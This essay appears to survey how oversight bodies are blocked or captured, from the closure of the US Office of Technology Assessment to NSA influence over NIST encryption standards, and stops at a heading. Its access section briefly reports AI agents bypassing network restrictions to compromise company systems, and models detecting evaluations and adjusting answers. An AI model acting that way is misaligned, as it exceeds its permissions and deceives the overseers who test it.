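# How governments, companies and militaries block or take over AI oversight bodies

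## What oversight and advisory bodies do, and how opponents can stop them

An oversight body is an organisation whose job is to check what the developers or users of a technology do, whether or not it can give them orders. Aviation, medicines and banking have had such bodies for decades, but those for artificial intelligence (AI) are new. Since 2023, several governments have founded AI safety institutes, which are state technical bodies that evaluate advanced models before or during their release. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel, some companies have internal safety committees, and private evaluators test models under contract. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

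Nearly all of these organisations are advisory bodies, which support other people's decisions by testing, assessing or advising but cannot give orders. (Military "decision support systems", by contrast, are software that processes data and proposes options to commanders.) A written mandate sets out what a body may examine, for whom, and with what powers. Governments, companies, armed forces and political movements have stopped, weakened or taken over such bodies, or plans for them, in AI and, earlier, in computer security, atomic energy and biological weapons.

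### How a body without powers can matter

An oversight body that cannot give orders can still change what decision-makers do if it knows something they need to know and can make them hear it, which may give opponents a reason to fight it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators of AI can ask, warn and publish but cannot stop anything, and that full control requires an identifiable person who can.

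What an oversight body can learn depends on its access. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, has won enough trust from leading developers to take part in pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. Companies grant this access at their discretion and can withdraw it at any time, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators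 permanent access at the level of its employees, and Sam Altman made the same voluntary commitment for OpenAI.

Access is of little use to people who cannot interpret what they see. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Testers also need increasing skill. The British institute has documented models that complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their answers.

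Whether others should believe an audit's result depends on the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry, and look for payment models that make them less dependent on the company they audit.

An advisory body can bring its views to decision-makers by publishing them or by having a formal role in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies on publication. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and the report endorses no policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a formal role. It recommends the safeguards that a new model needs before deployment, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions,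 according to company rules quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Leaders who want to ignore the group must at least reject its recommendation, and someone may later ask them why.

### The means of opposition

An opponent can go after any of these supports, or after the body as a whole. Nine means recur, often several at once.

- Preventing creation: critics killed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, according to *Position* (2025), a paper that favours more public oversight.
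- Excluding subjects from the mandate: when the British institute exchanged "safety" for "security" in its name, the concerns of civil society fell outside its scope, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues. A national security exclusion, a clause that puts military, defence or intelligence uses outside a law or a mandate, has a similar effect.
- Cutting money: the US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in this way in 1995.
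- Replacing leaders: three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had left the board by the end of that month.
- Moving authority elsewhere: the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when the State Department absorbed its functions, as *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) recounts.
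- Restricting publication: AI developers that open non-public information to assessors can substantially influence what the assessors publish and when, Brundage and colleagues write.
- Overriding by higher law: in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind national banks and federal thrifts, an example of preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law in the United States) that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe.
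- Shaping the rules from inside: in 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", meaning the new federal regulator of railroads.
- Punishing those who impose limits: some of the models that Carpenter and Moss review have a well-meaning regulator who backs down when an industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

Scholars often cite Olney's letter, in which he predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged and would protect them from hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss warn against reading too much into it. The letter records the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the outcome, and is not direct evidence that the prediction came true.

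### Regulatory capture

Olney had in mind what is now called regulatory capture, in which those a public body oversees steer it away from the public interest and towards their own. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Stigler never uses the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

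Stigler started from the power to coerce, which only the state has, and asked what an industry would want from it. He listed subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. An industry usually prefers control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

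He tested the idea on the weight limits that US states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. If railroads influenced the limits, the rules should be tighter where railroads ran mostly short hauls, on which trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The data fitted these predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

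This result is neat, but Carpenter and Moss think scholars have relied too heavily on this kind of evidence. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They argue that anyone who claims capture should set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, and then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest. The evidence should also show that the industry intended to cause this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, but even in that case Carpenter and Moss find intent and action hard to prove.

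The public interest is the hardest of these terms to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that one can infer it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This approach is less useful for AI because many oversight bodies were created by executive or company decision and have no statute.

Carpenter and Moss also change Stigler's account in ways that matter for AI. Stigler described industries that wanted regulation because it kept out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which organised firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. They treat capture as a matter of degree, so a partly captured agency may still do more good than none, and their contributors found only limited capture at agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration.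 They also allow that interests other than industry can capture a regulator, so the term could cover an army that gains control of its own inspectors. They think deregulation through openly elected institutions is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency on its own initiative. A legislature's public vote to abolish an advisory body may be a bad mistake, but calling it capture would require evidence of who brought the vote about and for what purpose.

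### Weakness by design

Capture theory mostly covers what happens to an agency once it is running. In a 1989 chapter, "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", the political scientist Terry Moe focused instead on how agencies are designed. His thesis, which Amy Zegart quotes in *Implementing Change*, is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." People who found a company want it to succeed, but a new agency comes out of a political fight whose losers get a say in how it will work.

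Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter with page references, outlines the argument. The groups that want an agency can seldom impose their whole design, so they bargain with opponents, who ask for arrangements that will slow the agency down. Opponents want politicians to be able to intervene and to direct the agency through appointments. They also want rights to present evidence, appeal and delay, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences. Each of these can look like good government, which presumably helps to get them adopted.

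The winners also weaken the agency. They know they may lose power at the next election, so they write detailed legislation that a later government will find hard to change. Those details also make the agency's work harder. Presidents then add a layer of control. In one of Moe's cases, business groups used political compromise to impose an "ingeniously fragmented set of bureaucratic arrangements" on the US workplace safety agency.

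Zegart applied this reasoning to national security, where there are few lobbies and the opponents are different. According to her figures, reported in Cepik (2002), *Novo institucionalismo e agências de segurança nacional*, 922 of the 9,138 pressure groups working on Congress in 1990 had anything to do with international affairs, fewer than the 1,054 concerned with health. Legislators therefore gain little by getting involved, and the fight takes place inside the executive, between a new agency and the departments that already do part of its job.

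Zegart's *Flawed by Design* examines how opponents weakened three US agencies in the late 1940s. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments protected their own intelligence branches, and the Central Intelligence Agency began without the statutory authority to fulfil its role. Navy opposition left the Joint Chiefs of Staff with an ineffective design that lasted nearly forty years. Only the National Security Council recovered, because several presidents used loopholes in its founding act to rebuild its staff.

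Cepik admires the book but thinks that Zegart trusts presidents too much and neglects how agencies' tasks and the technology they need shape their design. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also sees limits in theories that agencies are deliberately designed to fail, and points out that "security" is an ambiguous category of government work. These are fair objections to the claim that sabotage explains most bad design, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that rivals attempt sabotage when they get the chance. An AI testing body whose work touches military or intelligence uses can expect trouble from companies, as in Moe's account, and from government departments, as in Zegart's.

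Moe and Zegart both see the greatest danger to an agency at the start. Moe held that the choices made when an agency is designed and given its mandate normally last longer and matter more than later ones. Zegart ranked initial design above outside events and the changing interests of the people involved. She writes that established agencies are hard to abolish because some interest group or elected official will always resist. A new body has less protection because it has published little and few officials rely on it yet. If it tests AI models, it probably also depends on access that others grant. The British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Although the risk is greatest early on, older bodies can still be closed, as Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment after more than twenty years. A body can also recover from a weak start, as the National Security Council did.

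### The case for resisting oversight

Opposition to an oversight body need not be cynical, and some of the arguments for it are good ones.

Voters can remove a president or a legislator but not a technical expert. How much risk a country should accept for a given benefit is largely a question of values, and expertise gives no one special authority to answer it. If a body in effect answers that question and elected officials cannot redirect it, the body has taken the decision away from the people entitled to make it. Moe's own analysis supports the critics, because the insulation that protects an agency from interference also lets this year's majority bind the next one. Dickinson (2026) adds in *Law Proofing the Future* that when formal rule-making becomes slow and risky, agencies turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which makes them less democratically accountable. This criticism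 applies less to an advisory body, which decides nothing, though a minister may find it hard in practice to release a system that official testers have called unsafe.

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how testers got a model to plan a cyberattack, which attackers could use. Brundage and colleagues want much stronger audits than exist today, but they accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. They propose giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the content of a decision record may be kept secret, but never its existence. That limit on secrecy seems about right, though outsiders would still be unable to check the most serious findings for themselves.

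Rules also cost money, and the cost falls unevenly. Stigler cited an estimate that federal review, with its delays, raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even rules that benefit health or safety can harm competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Dickinson expects the same in AI, with the largest technology companies shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He also doubts that officials can know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it. He would rather rely on general laws covering fraud, contract and compensation for harm, which courts can adapt case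 by case.

Courts, however, mostly act after the damage is done. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply, in effect, that some decisions cannot be reversed, and that those can be controlled only if someone can intervene beforehand. Much of the dispute depends on whether lawsuits will be able to repair the harms from advanced AI.

Oversight bodies can also be abused. Officials can enforce rules selectively against companies they dislike. Testers who see unreleased models hold secrets that competitors and foreign spies would value. Developers on close terms with the testers may turn the tests into a barrier for other developers, and *Signals in the Noise* reports a concern that such close relationships, though necessary for access, invite capture and weaken the willingness to enforce rules. Someone who cares a great deal about AI safety could oppose a particular body for these reasons.

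The arguments for opposing oversight bodies support some methods better than others. The belief that elected officials should decide supports a legislator who votes in public to narrow a body's mandate, but not a company that withholds an unwelcome report or an official who punishes its author.

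## The US Congress closes its technology advisers, 1972 to 1995

For more than two decades the US Congress had its own advisory body on science and technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members created it because they distrusted the advice they got from presidents. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved the programme. Worry about the environment also played a part, but *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that the main reason was the wish for advice independent of the executive branch.

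The bill met opposition from the start. The economist Larry Ruff told a House hearing in 1970 that nobody could predict the effects of a technology and that the market should guide it. Some critics in industry called the idea "technology arrestment". In the 1972 House debate, H.R. Gross of Iowa asked why Congress needed "one more boondoggling board" when its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), could hire a few people to do the same work.

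Jack Brooks of Texas had a different worry, that the president would control the governing board. Under the original bill the president would have chosen four of its members, and Brooks thought the president would also sway the two heads of congressional agencies who sat on it. Those six would pick the director, and together the seven would outvote the other four members. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favor, and Republicans voted 79 to 76 against.

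### How the office worked

The final law gave the board twelve voting members, six from each chamber, with the parties equal in both. The chair alternated between House and Senate. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study, so an ordinary member of Congress could not commission one.

For each study, the office brought together outside experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, and its own staff generally wrote the report. The report set out several policies and the likely consequences of each, without choosing between them. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, told the newsletter Statecraft that the office made recommendations only in its first assessment and soon saw that as a mistake (*How to Assess the Future's Technologies*). The law required executive agencies to supply information. The board could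 also issue subpoenas but never did, because its members included powerful committee chairs who could press a reluctant agency themselves.

The office produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143. The American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995) lists 190 employees, perhaps because it included contractors, and a final annual budget of $21.97 million.

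Some of this work affected legislation. In the 1980s, electric utilities warned Congress that competition would make the power system collapse. The office found that deregulation was technically feasible if Congress did it carefully, and Blair recalls that John Dingell, the congressman caught between the two sides, was grateful. During the Clean Air Act debates later that decade, staff members worked out for both parties how specific provisions would affect individual states.

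The office took years to earn that sort of trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Board members had their own aides working inside the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of study priorities. Committee chairs saw this as a threat to their own requests, and he lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, focused the office on what committees wanted and kept it out of partisan fights as far as he could.

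### The case against it

Critics repeatedly accused the office of duplication. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that set the office's budget, said colleagues often told him that it repeated other agencies' work and that its studies ended up in a warehouse. The journalist Donald Lambro was harsher in *Fat City*, his 1980 book about government waste. He called the studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored", and thought they followed Kennedy's opinions.

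The complaint about bias grew with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the office published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a professor who later became secretary of defense, that doubted the shield would work. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of wanting to discredit the programme, and cited experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory who disputed the paper's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons supported the paper, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. The administration also accused the office of exposing defence secrets, but Kunkle says the accusation did not hold up. Two more critical reports followed, in 1985 and 1988, and Senator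 Jesse Helms declared that the office had given up any pretence of objectivity.

After 1984 the office mostly stayed out of such disputes. Kunkle thinks this caution made the office easier to call redundant, because by answering committees' questions and avoiding controversy it looked more like the other congressional agencies.

### How Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising smaller government in their Contract with America, and they started with Congress itself. AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA was less than 1 percent of that budget, but closing it would provide about a ninth of the cut.

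Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, said that the GAO, the Congressional Research Service or the National Academy of Sciences could do the office's work. He did not argue that the office had failed, and he praised its "invaluable service" and its solid professionals.

Defenders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came close to saving part of it. On 21 June 1995 the House voted 228 to 201 to amend a rescue plan along lines proposed by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who wanted to cut the office's budget to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The House then rejected the amended plan, AIP reported. Democrats protested at how the vote had been handled, and members argued about it the next day (Congressional Record, 1995). The House reversed itself by 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995).

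The Senate's appropriations committee opposed the transfer because it thought the merger would harm the Research Service. On 20 July the full Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment to save the office, and negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The bill included $6,115,000 for an "orderly shutdown". President Clinton vetoed it only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before dealing with the rest of the budget, and the same text soon became law. The office closed at the end of September.

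Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office. The office depended on a yearly appropriation, so its opponents only had to keep its money out of a bill that Congress needed to pass anyway, without persuading anyone that the founding law was wrong. Its defenders had to win in both chambers, and they won in the House but lost in the Senate. Defunding an advisory body is easier than abolishing it by statute, and it can look like routine budgeting.

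### Why the office closed

Partisan hostility seems to be only part of the explanation. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, described the office as a bureaucracy of mostly liberal Democrats who often gave bad advice, and the missile defence reports had left some Republicans bitter. But Houghton, himself a Republican, led the attempt to save the office's work, with support from prominent conservatives such as Henry Hyde. Blair, who was there during the missile dispute, doubts that the dispute was the main cause of the closure. As a former manager he has a reason to defend the reports, but he is easier to believe because he also faults the office.

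Blair puts more weight on symbolism. The GAO lost far more people in those years, but closing OTA let the new majority announce that it had eliminated an entire agency. Saving money did not by itself require closing OTA, which fits this account. Houghton's plan would have cut about a third of the office's budget and kept its function.

The office's slowness is a weaker explanation, because the alternative Congress preferred was equally slow. A full assessment commonly took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, complained, fairly, that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. This probably lost the office some support. But studies by the National Academies, which Packard's committee named as a substitute, also took about 18 months on average, and often needed another six to nine months of contracting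 before they could start.

OTA's lack of support among members of Congress seems to have mattered most. Committee chairs and their staff used the office, but most members had little contact with it. Blair estimates that a third of the membership changed in the Congress that took office in 1995, and says the newcomers neither knew what OTA was nor cared. The Federation of American Scientists also blames a lack of demand. The rule that only committees could order studies had reassured members in 1972 that the office would serve them, but it left the office vulnerable when the chairs changed. Moe's theory would predict this kind of delayed effect from the office's design. The closure's symbolic value explains why the new majority acted in 1995, and distrust of the office's politics made the decision easier. Neither Blair nor the Research Service attributes the closure to industry lobbying, so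 there is little basis for calling it regulatory capture.

Events after the closure also count against the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Requests from Congress to the National Academies rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, then fell back to the old level within a few years. The Research Service never received instructions to carry out technology assessments. In 1999 it spread most of its science specialists across other divisions. Blair thinks this weakened its coverage, but its managers thought the coverage improved. Other agencies could have done more of OTA's work, as Packard said, but for years they did not.

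### Attempts to replace or revive it

The GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, came closest to replacing OTA. In 2002 Congress paid for a trial assessment of biometric technology for border control, and by April 2020 the GAO had published 16 assessments. In 2019 it set up a separate science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. Critics doubt that an agency of auditors will be good at looking ahead or setting out policy options. Blair told Statecraft that the GAO had not reproduced the peer review and access to experts that made OTA's work strong.

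Because OTA's statute survives, Congress could in principle restart the office just by funding it, but attempts to bring it back have repeatedly failed. In 2004 Representative Rush Holt's attempt to restore some of the lost capability failed in the House by 115 to 252, according to AIP's *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Later proposals for only $2.5 million lost by 179 to 223 in 2016, 191 to 236 in 2017 and 195 to 217 in 2018, the last largely on party lines, as Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported. In 2019 a Democratic House approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out.

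That year the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), which studies how government bodies work, reported on the problem at Congress's request. It proposed strengthening the GAO and the Research Service and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser. Its panel never evaluated reviving OTA, though some readers took these proposals as advice against it. One panel member, Michael McCord, testified that it would be wrong to say the panel thought reviving OTA was a terrible idea, but that Congress had declined to revive it for some 25 years and might not sustain a new office.

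NAPA's findings support the opponents' best argument, that Congress has plenty of advice but too little capacity to use it. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and another long report is of little use to a member with nobody to read it. Gingrich went further and asked why members should put a filter between themselves and scientists. Blair answers that a house buyer hears from plenty of people but still needs an independent inspector. He has a point, because the scientists who approach Congress may disagree or have a stake in the outcome, and members cannot easily tell whom to believe.

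Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill in 2019 that had a Republican sponsor in the Senate and addressed some of the old weaknesses. It would have let any member request a study and let staff give quick briefings without waiting for the board's review. A 2023 version attracted eleven sponsors, all Democrats, and never left committee, as LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) shows.

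AI has strengthened the campaign. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, both called for a revival that autumn. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) points out that lobbyists for AI companies are offering draft bills to lawmakers who have few experts of their own to judge them. A congressional commission on biotechnology has been more cautious. Its draft Tech FUTURES Act (2026) would write the GAO's technology team into law, and its draft Tech CONNECT Act (2026) would create the science adviser's office that NAPA proposed. The GAO team may need the protection. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to the GAO's funding, according to *OTA*, a page on the campaign by the advocacy group CSRL.

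On 29 October 2026 Takano, three other Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a new bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's office. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. Even if it becomes law, the new office will need an appropriation, and Congress has refused to fund OTA since it closed.

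## A spy agency and a civilian standards office contest computer security, 1984 to 2014

*Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, which the Office of Technology Assessment published a year before the office closed, examined a dispute over who should set security standards for the US government's civilian computers. The dispute was between the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that makes and breaks codes, and the National Bureau of Standards, a small Commerce Department office that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Congress gave the job to the standards office, but the NSA kept a large say in how the office did it.

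### Why the NSA cared about civilian standards

The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and it also protects the American government's own. These two jobs conflict when the government chooses a public standard for encryption, the scrambling of data so that only the holder of a key can read it. A federal standard binds only federal agencies, but companies tend to build it into products they sell to everyone. A strong cipher that protects an American bank may therefore also protect a foreign ministry whose messages the NSA wants to read. The agency's director told Congress in 1994 that its intelligence mission depended on being able to "collect and understand foreign communications".

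Both interests shaped the Data Encryption Standard, which the Bureau adopted in 1977. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all possible keys. It also pressed for a key of only 48 bits, which would have made that attack easier, but settled for 56. The NSA's advice was expert, but outsiders could not easily tell which parts served the users.

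### The directive of 1984

On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (1984), or NSDD-145, which greatly widened the NSA's role. It covered classified systems and also those holding "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. The reasoning was that a foreign power could learn secrets by collecting enough harmless facts. The directive made the NSA's director the national manager for computer security, with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments". The Bureau could issue security standards only with the approval of a steering group of senior officials.

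The committee that wrote the operating policies had 12 voting members from defense and intelligence bodies and 10 from civilian ones, and an assistant secretary of defense chaired it. Defense officials pointed out that civilian cabinet members dominated the steering group above it. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memorandum that "NSA engineered" the directive and so removed the Bureau from the work. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memorandum and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

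The GAO, Congress's auditor, had surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one of them vulnerable. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive "a positive step", but three months later the auditors were worried about its open-ended scope.

In October 1986 John Poindexter, the president's national security adviser, greatly widened the scope. His policy defined sensitive information to include anything that could affect "other federal government interests", among them economic, financial and agricultural ones. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Database companies feared limits on what they could sell. Banks separately complained that the NSA was refusing to recertify the Data Encryption Standard, which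 they used to protect money transfers.

### Congress chooses the civilians

Jack Brooks of Texas was the NSA's leading opponent in Congress. He had written the 1965 law that made the Commerce Department responsible for federal computer standards, and had earlier kept presidential appointees off OTA's board. He called NSDD-145 "one of the most ill-advised and potentially troublesome directives ever issued", according to CAFE's *The Basement of the White House*. In 1985, Representative Dan Glickman introduced a modest bill on training federal employees, which Brooks's committee turned into a civilian alternative to the directive.

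An official who followed the bill for the CIA wrote in the agency's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986) that the NSA's strategy for stopping it was "one of delay in the hope that time will run out". The White House budget office did not want the CIA to ask for improvements, because a better bill would be harder to oppose. The bill reached the House floor at the end of the session under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and failed. The available evidence does not show how much the NSA's delays contributed to the bill's defeat.

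Glickman reintroduced the bill in January 1987. Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that it would duplicate work his agency already did well. Critics of OTA made the same complaint, but Odom had better grounds for it. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records that Kammer supported the bill but conceded that the NSA had technical skills his Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. Milton Socolar of the GAO favored civilian control in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) but warned that the Bureau's capability would have to grow significantly.

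The committee accepted that the NSA knew more about computer security, but it objected to a military agency deciding how civilians should handle unclassified information. It also objected to a president setting such a policy without legislation or public debate. The new national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees, and the bill became law in January 1988.

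Under the U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), the Bureau developed the standards for sensitive information and used the NSA's guidelines only to the extent it found them suitable. A national security exclusion kept classified systems and certain military and intelligence systems outside the Bureau's authority. The president could reject or change a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify Congress and publish the decision, so any move to overrule the Bureau on security grounds would have to be public.

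### The memorandum of 1989

That arrangement lasted little more than a year. In March 1989 the head of the NSA and the acting director of NIST signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry out the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). The acting director, Kammer, had argued for the bill two years earlier.

The memorandum set up a Technical Working Group with three members from each agency. The group would review all proposed techniques for securing sensitive information before NIST disclosed them to the public, to check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody could act on the disputed matter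 until it was resolved.

With equal numbers, NIST could never outvote the NSA, and a deadlock stopped the project. Critics called this a veto, which is slightly too strong because the president could side with NIST and let the proposal proceed. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress that NIST seemed to have granted the NSA "more than the consultative role" in the act. He noted that Commerce had put itself in the position of having to appeal to the president to go ahead with its own work. The memorandum also required NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without re-evaluating them.

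The agencies replied that the review covered only research proposals and that NIST kept full authority over finished standards. NSA officials added that the act's objection procedure came too late, because once NIST proposed a technique publicly, foreign governments could use it whatever the president decided. This is a serious argument that applies to any technology that is easy to copy, and it justifies consulting the NSA early. But it does not justify stopping work by default when the two agencies disagree, or keeping the disagreement from Congress.

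Officials also told the Office of Technology Assessment that nobody had ever used the act's appeal procedure, which they took as proof that the two agencies worked well together. This is weak evidence, since the NSA did not need a public appeal if it could get its way in the working group. The office's analysts replied that an arrangement could satisfy both agencies and still fall short of what Congress wanted.

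NIST's shortage of money and expertise may explain why it agreed. Its computer security program received $1.0 million from Congress in 1988, $2.7 million in 1989 and $4.4 million in 1994, while its staff grew from 17 to fewer than 40. From 1990, 30 to 40 percent of the program's total funding came from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department. Congress had transferred the legal duty to NIST, but most of the cryptographers remained at the NSA, and the reasons for the NSA's objections were often classified. An office in that position will probably give way often, even if its staff are honest and its mandate is clear. Zegart's account of departments defending their territory inside the executive fits the case better than regulatory capture does, because NIST did not oversee the NSA. The same division between legal duty and expertise matters in the 2026 contest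 over who tests AI models for the US government.

### The signature standard and the Clipper chip

The NSA's influence is easiest to trace in the Digital Signature Standard. In 1982 the Bureau asked for proposals for a standard based on public-key cryptography, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Such a system can sign messages to prove who sent them, and some versions can also encrypt. GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that the Bureau dropped the project at the NSA's request.

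NIST tried again in 1989 through the new working group. Its members at first preferred RSA, a well-known method that could both sign and encrypt. In 1991 NIST instead proposed a method from the NSA that could only sign, and the GAO attributed the lack of encryption to NSA and FBI concerns. NIST also wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying, and RSA was patented. The NSA objected that the group's released minutes gave an incomplete picture, and said that NIST's managers had agreed with the choice.

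Outsiders saw the proposal only after the agencies had worked on it for about two years. They criticised it as too weak, and the agencies raised the maximum key size from 512 to 1,024 bits. NIST issued the standard in May 1994, twelve years after the Bureau's first request for proposals. Public comment improved the standard but came too late to change the basic choice.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip as a way to give people strong encryption without shutting out the police. Each chip would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Two escrow agents would each hold part of a key that could decrypt the calls, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts. Clinton Brooks of the NSA defended the plan by saying that other countries simply restricted encryption, while the Clipper plan offered citizens good privacy and still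 allowed lawful wiretaps. The NSA had been developing the system for more than three years before the government asked for public comment.

NIST adopted the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, told Congress that a Commerce Department standard seemed to be under the "effective control" of a Defense Department agency. Because Skipjack was secret, manufacturers could put it only in tamper-resistant hardware, not ordinary software, and independent experts could not examine it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the system's police access feature and still use the encryption.

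The NSA's influence over NIST produced an official standard, but the Clipper chip failed, mainly because few people outside government wanted it. Buyers, especially those abroad, had no reason to choose a product whose keys the US government could obtain when they could get encryption without that feature. By June 1994 NIST held keys for 17,000 chips, while the two escrow facilities were estimated to cost $16 million a year to run. The administration began looking for alternatives that summer and had given up on Clipper by 1996.

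### An open competition

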